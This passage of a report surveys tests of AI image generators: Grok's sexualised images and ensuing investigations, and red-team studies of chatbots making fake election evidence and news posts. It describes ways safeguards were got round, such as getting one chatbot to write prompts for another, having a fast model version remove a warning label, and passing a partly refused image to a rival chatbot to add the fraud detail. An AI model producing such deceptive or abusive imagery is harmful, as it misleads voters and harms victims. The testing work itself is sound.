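X said that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. X and xAI did not answer the Times' questions. In early January, while the images were spreading, X's head of product celebrated record levels of engagement and didn't mention them. (Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.)

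X was also slow to remove what Grok had posted. As of 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct URL.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations, and several countries banned Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January (Common Sense Media, 2026). French prosecutors later raided X's offices in Paris. The Decoder reports that they were investigating several allegations, including sexual deepfakes and helping to distribute CSAM, and that they summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to hearings in April.

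### Election images from other chatbots

Chatbots can also be compared on fake election pictures, which several groups have asked many of them to make. In an early test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) gave 40 prompts about the US presidential election to ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. All four tools had rules against misleading content, but they produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tries.

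The Brennan Center ran a larger study between February and August 2026, which first tested text responses. Testers posed as people who believed false claims about elections, such as that voting machines were rigged, and asked six chatbots about those claims. All six disputed every claim, even under pressure, although half of their answers contained a factual error or a bad citation.

The testers then asked chatbots to write 100 prompts that would work in any image tool and produce fake evidence. Most refused because the prompts would spread disinformation. Grok warned that some of the pictures could lead to unrest, but noted that election disinformation was not on its list of forbidden activities and wrote the prompts. According to Norden, every AI tool then made "at least a decent number" of deceptive images and other media, many of them very convincing. One example was an official-looking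 memo that reported millions of ineligible voters.

Chatbots that had rejected false claims in text could still generate images illustrating them. UniSAFE found a similar gap, with hosted models doing better with text than with images. Refusing to write image prompts also didn't help much when one competing chatbot would write them for anyone.

Different versions of the same chatbot also behaved differently. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's slower version would make a fake government memo only with a visible label and refused to remove the label. The fast version removed the label on request. Some refusals were only partial, with the tool drawing nearly everything in the request but leaving out the one detail that suggested fraud. In one case, the testers gave the resulting image to another company's chatbot,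 which added the missing detail.

In October 2026, the Brennan Center repeated its tests on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company, OpenAI. ChatGPT now responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons, and the difference between its fast and slow versions had mostly disappeared. When asked for the memo, the fast version drew a cartoon and the slow one refused. A cartoon is a sensible compromise because it can illustrate a claim without being mistaken for evidence.

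Two other companies' tools had become easier to misuse. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), Google's Gemini made more realistic images than it had in spring and no longer added a visible watermark, though it kept an invisible one. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting, which it had refused to do in April, though some of the text was garbled. The other tools changed little.

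These results are hard to compare with the rates in other studies, because "a decent number" isn't a percentage. A change on one prompt is also weak evidence, because if Meta AI had agreed half the time on both dates, trying once on each date would still produce a refusal and then a picture one time in four. ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing, because Ahmed describes it as consistent across the election-fraud prompts.

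It may not extend to other political pictures. In the same month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new generator made pictures supporting false claims about candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center asked mainly for fake evidence of fraud, such as tampered ballots, whereas NewsGuard asked for false pictures about particular politicians. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards more against the first kind of request than the second.

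In an earlier test by NewsGuard, the rate was even higher for Google's Nano Banana Pro, which made pictures for all 30 false claims on the first attempt. If those claims are a fair sample of their kind, this result is strong evidence that the true rate is above 90%.

Other tests confirm that a chatbot can be strict about one subject and lax about another. In a test described in the Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center, a research centre for digital journalism, asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Grok had almost no limits. OpenAI's ChatGPT allowed about half of the figures, but its video app Sora was highly restrictive.

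CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, asked four chatbots to make fake posts from real news organisations. Meta AI, which became more willing to fake a government order, was the strictest in this test. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, ChatGPT made almost all of the posts, Gemini imitated The New York Times and the BBC, and Microsoft's Copilot added a visible AI label. German news outlets were easier to fake than English-language ones, perhaps because developers had tested their safeguards mostly in English.
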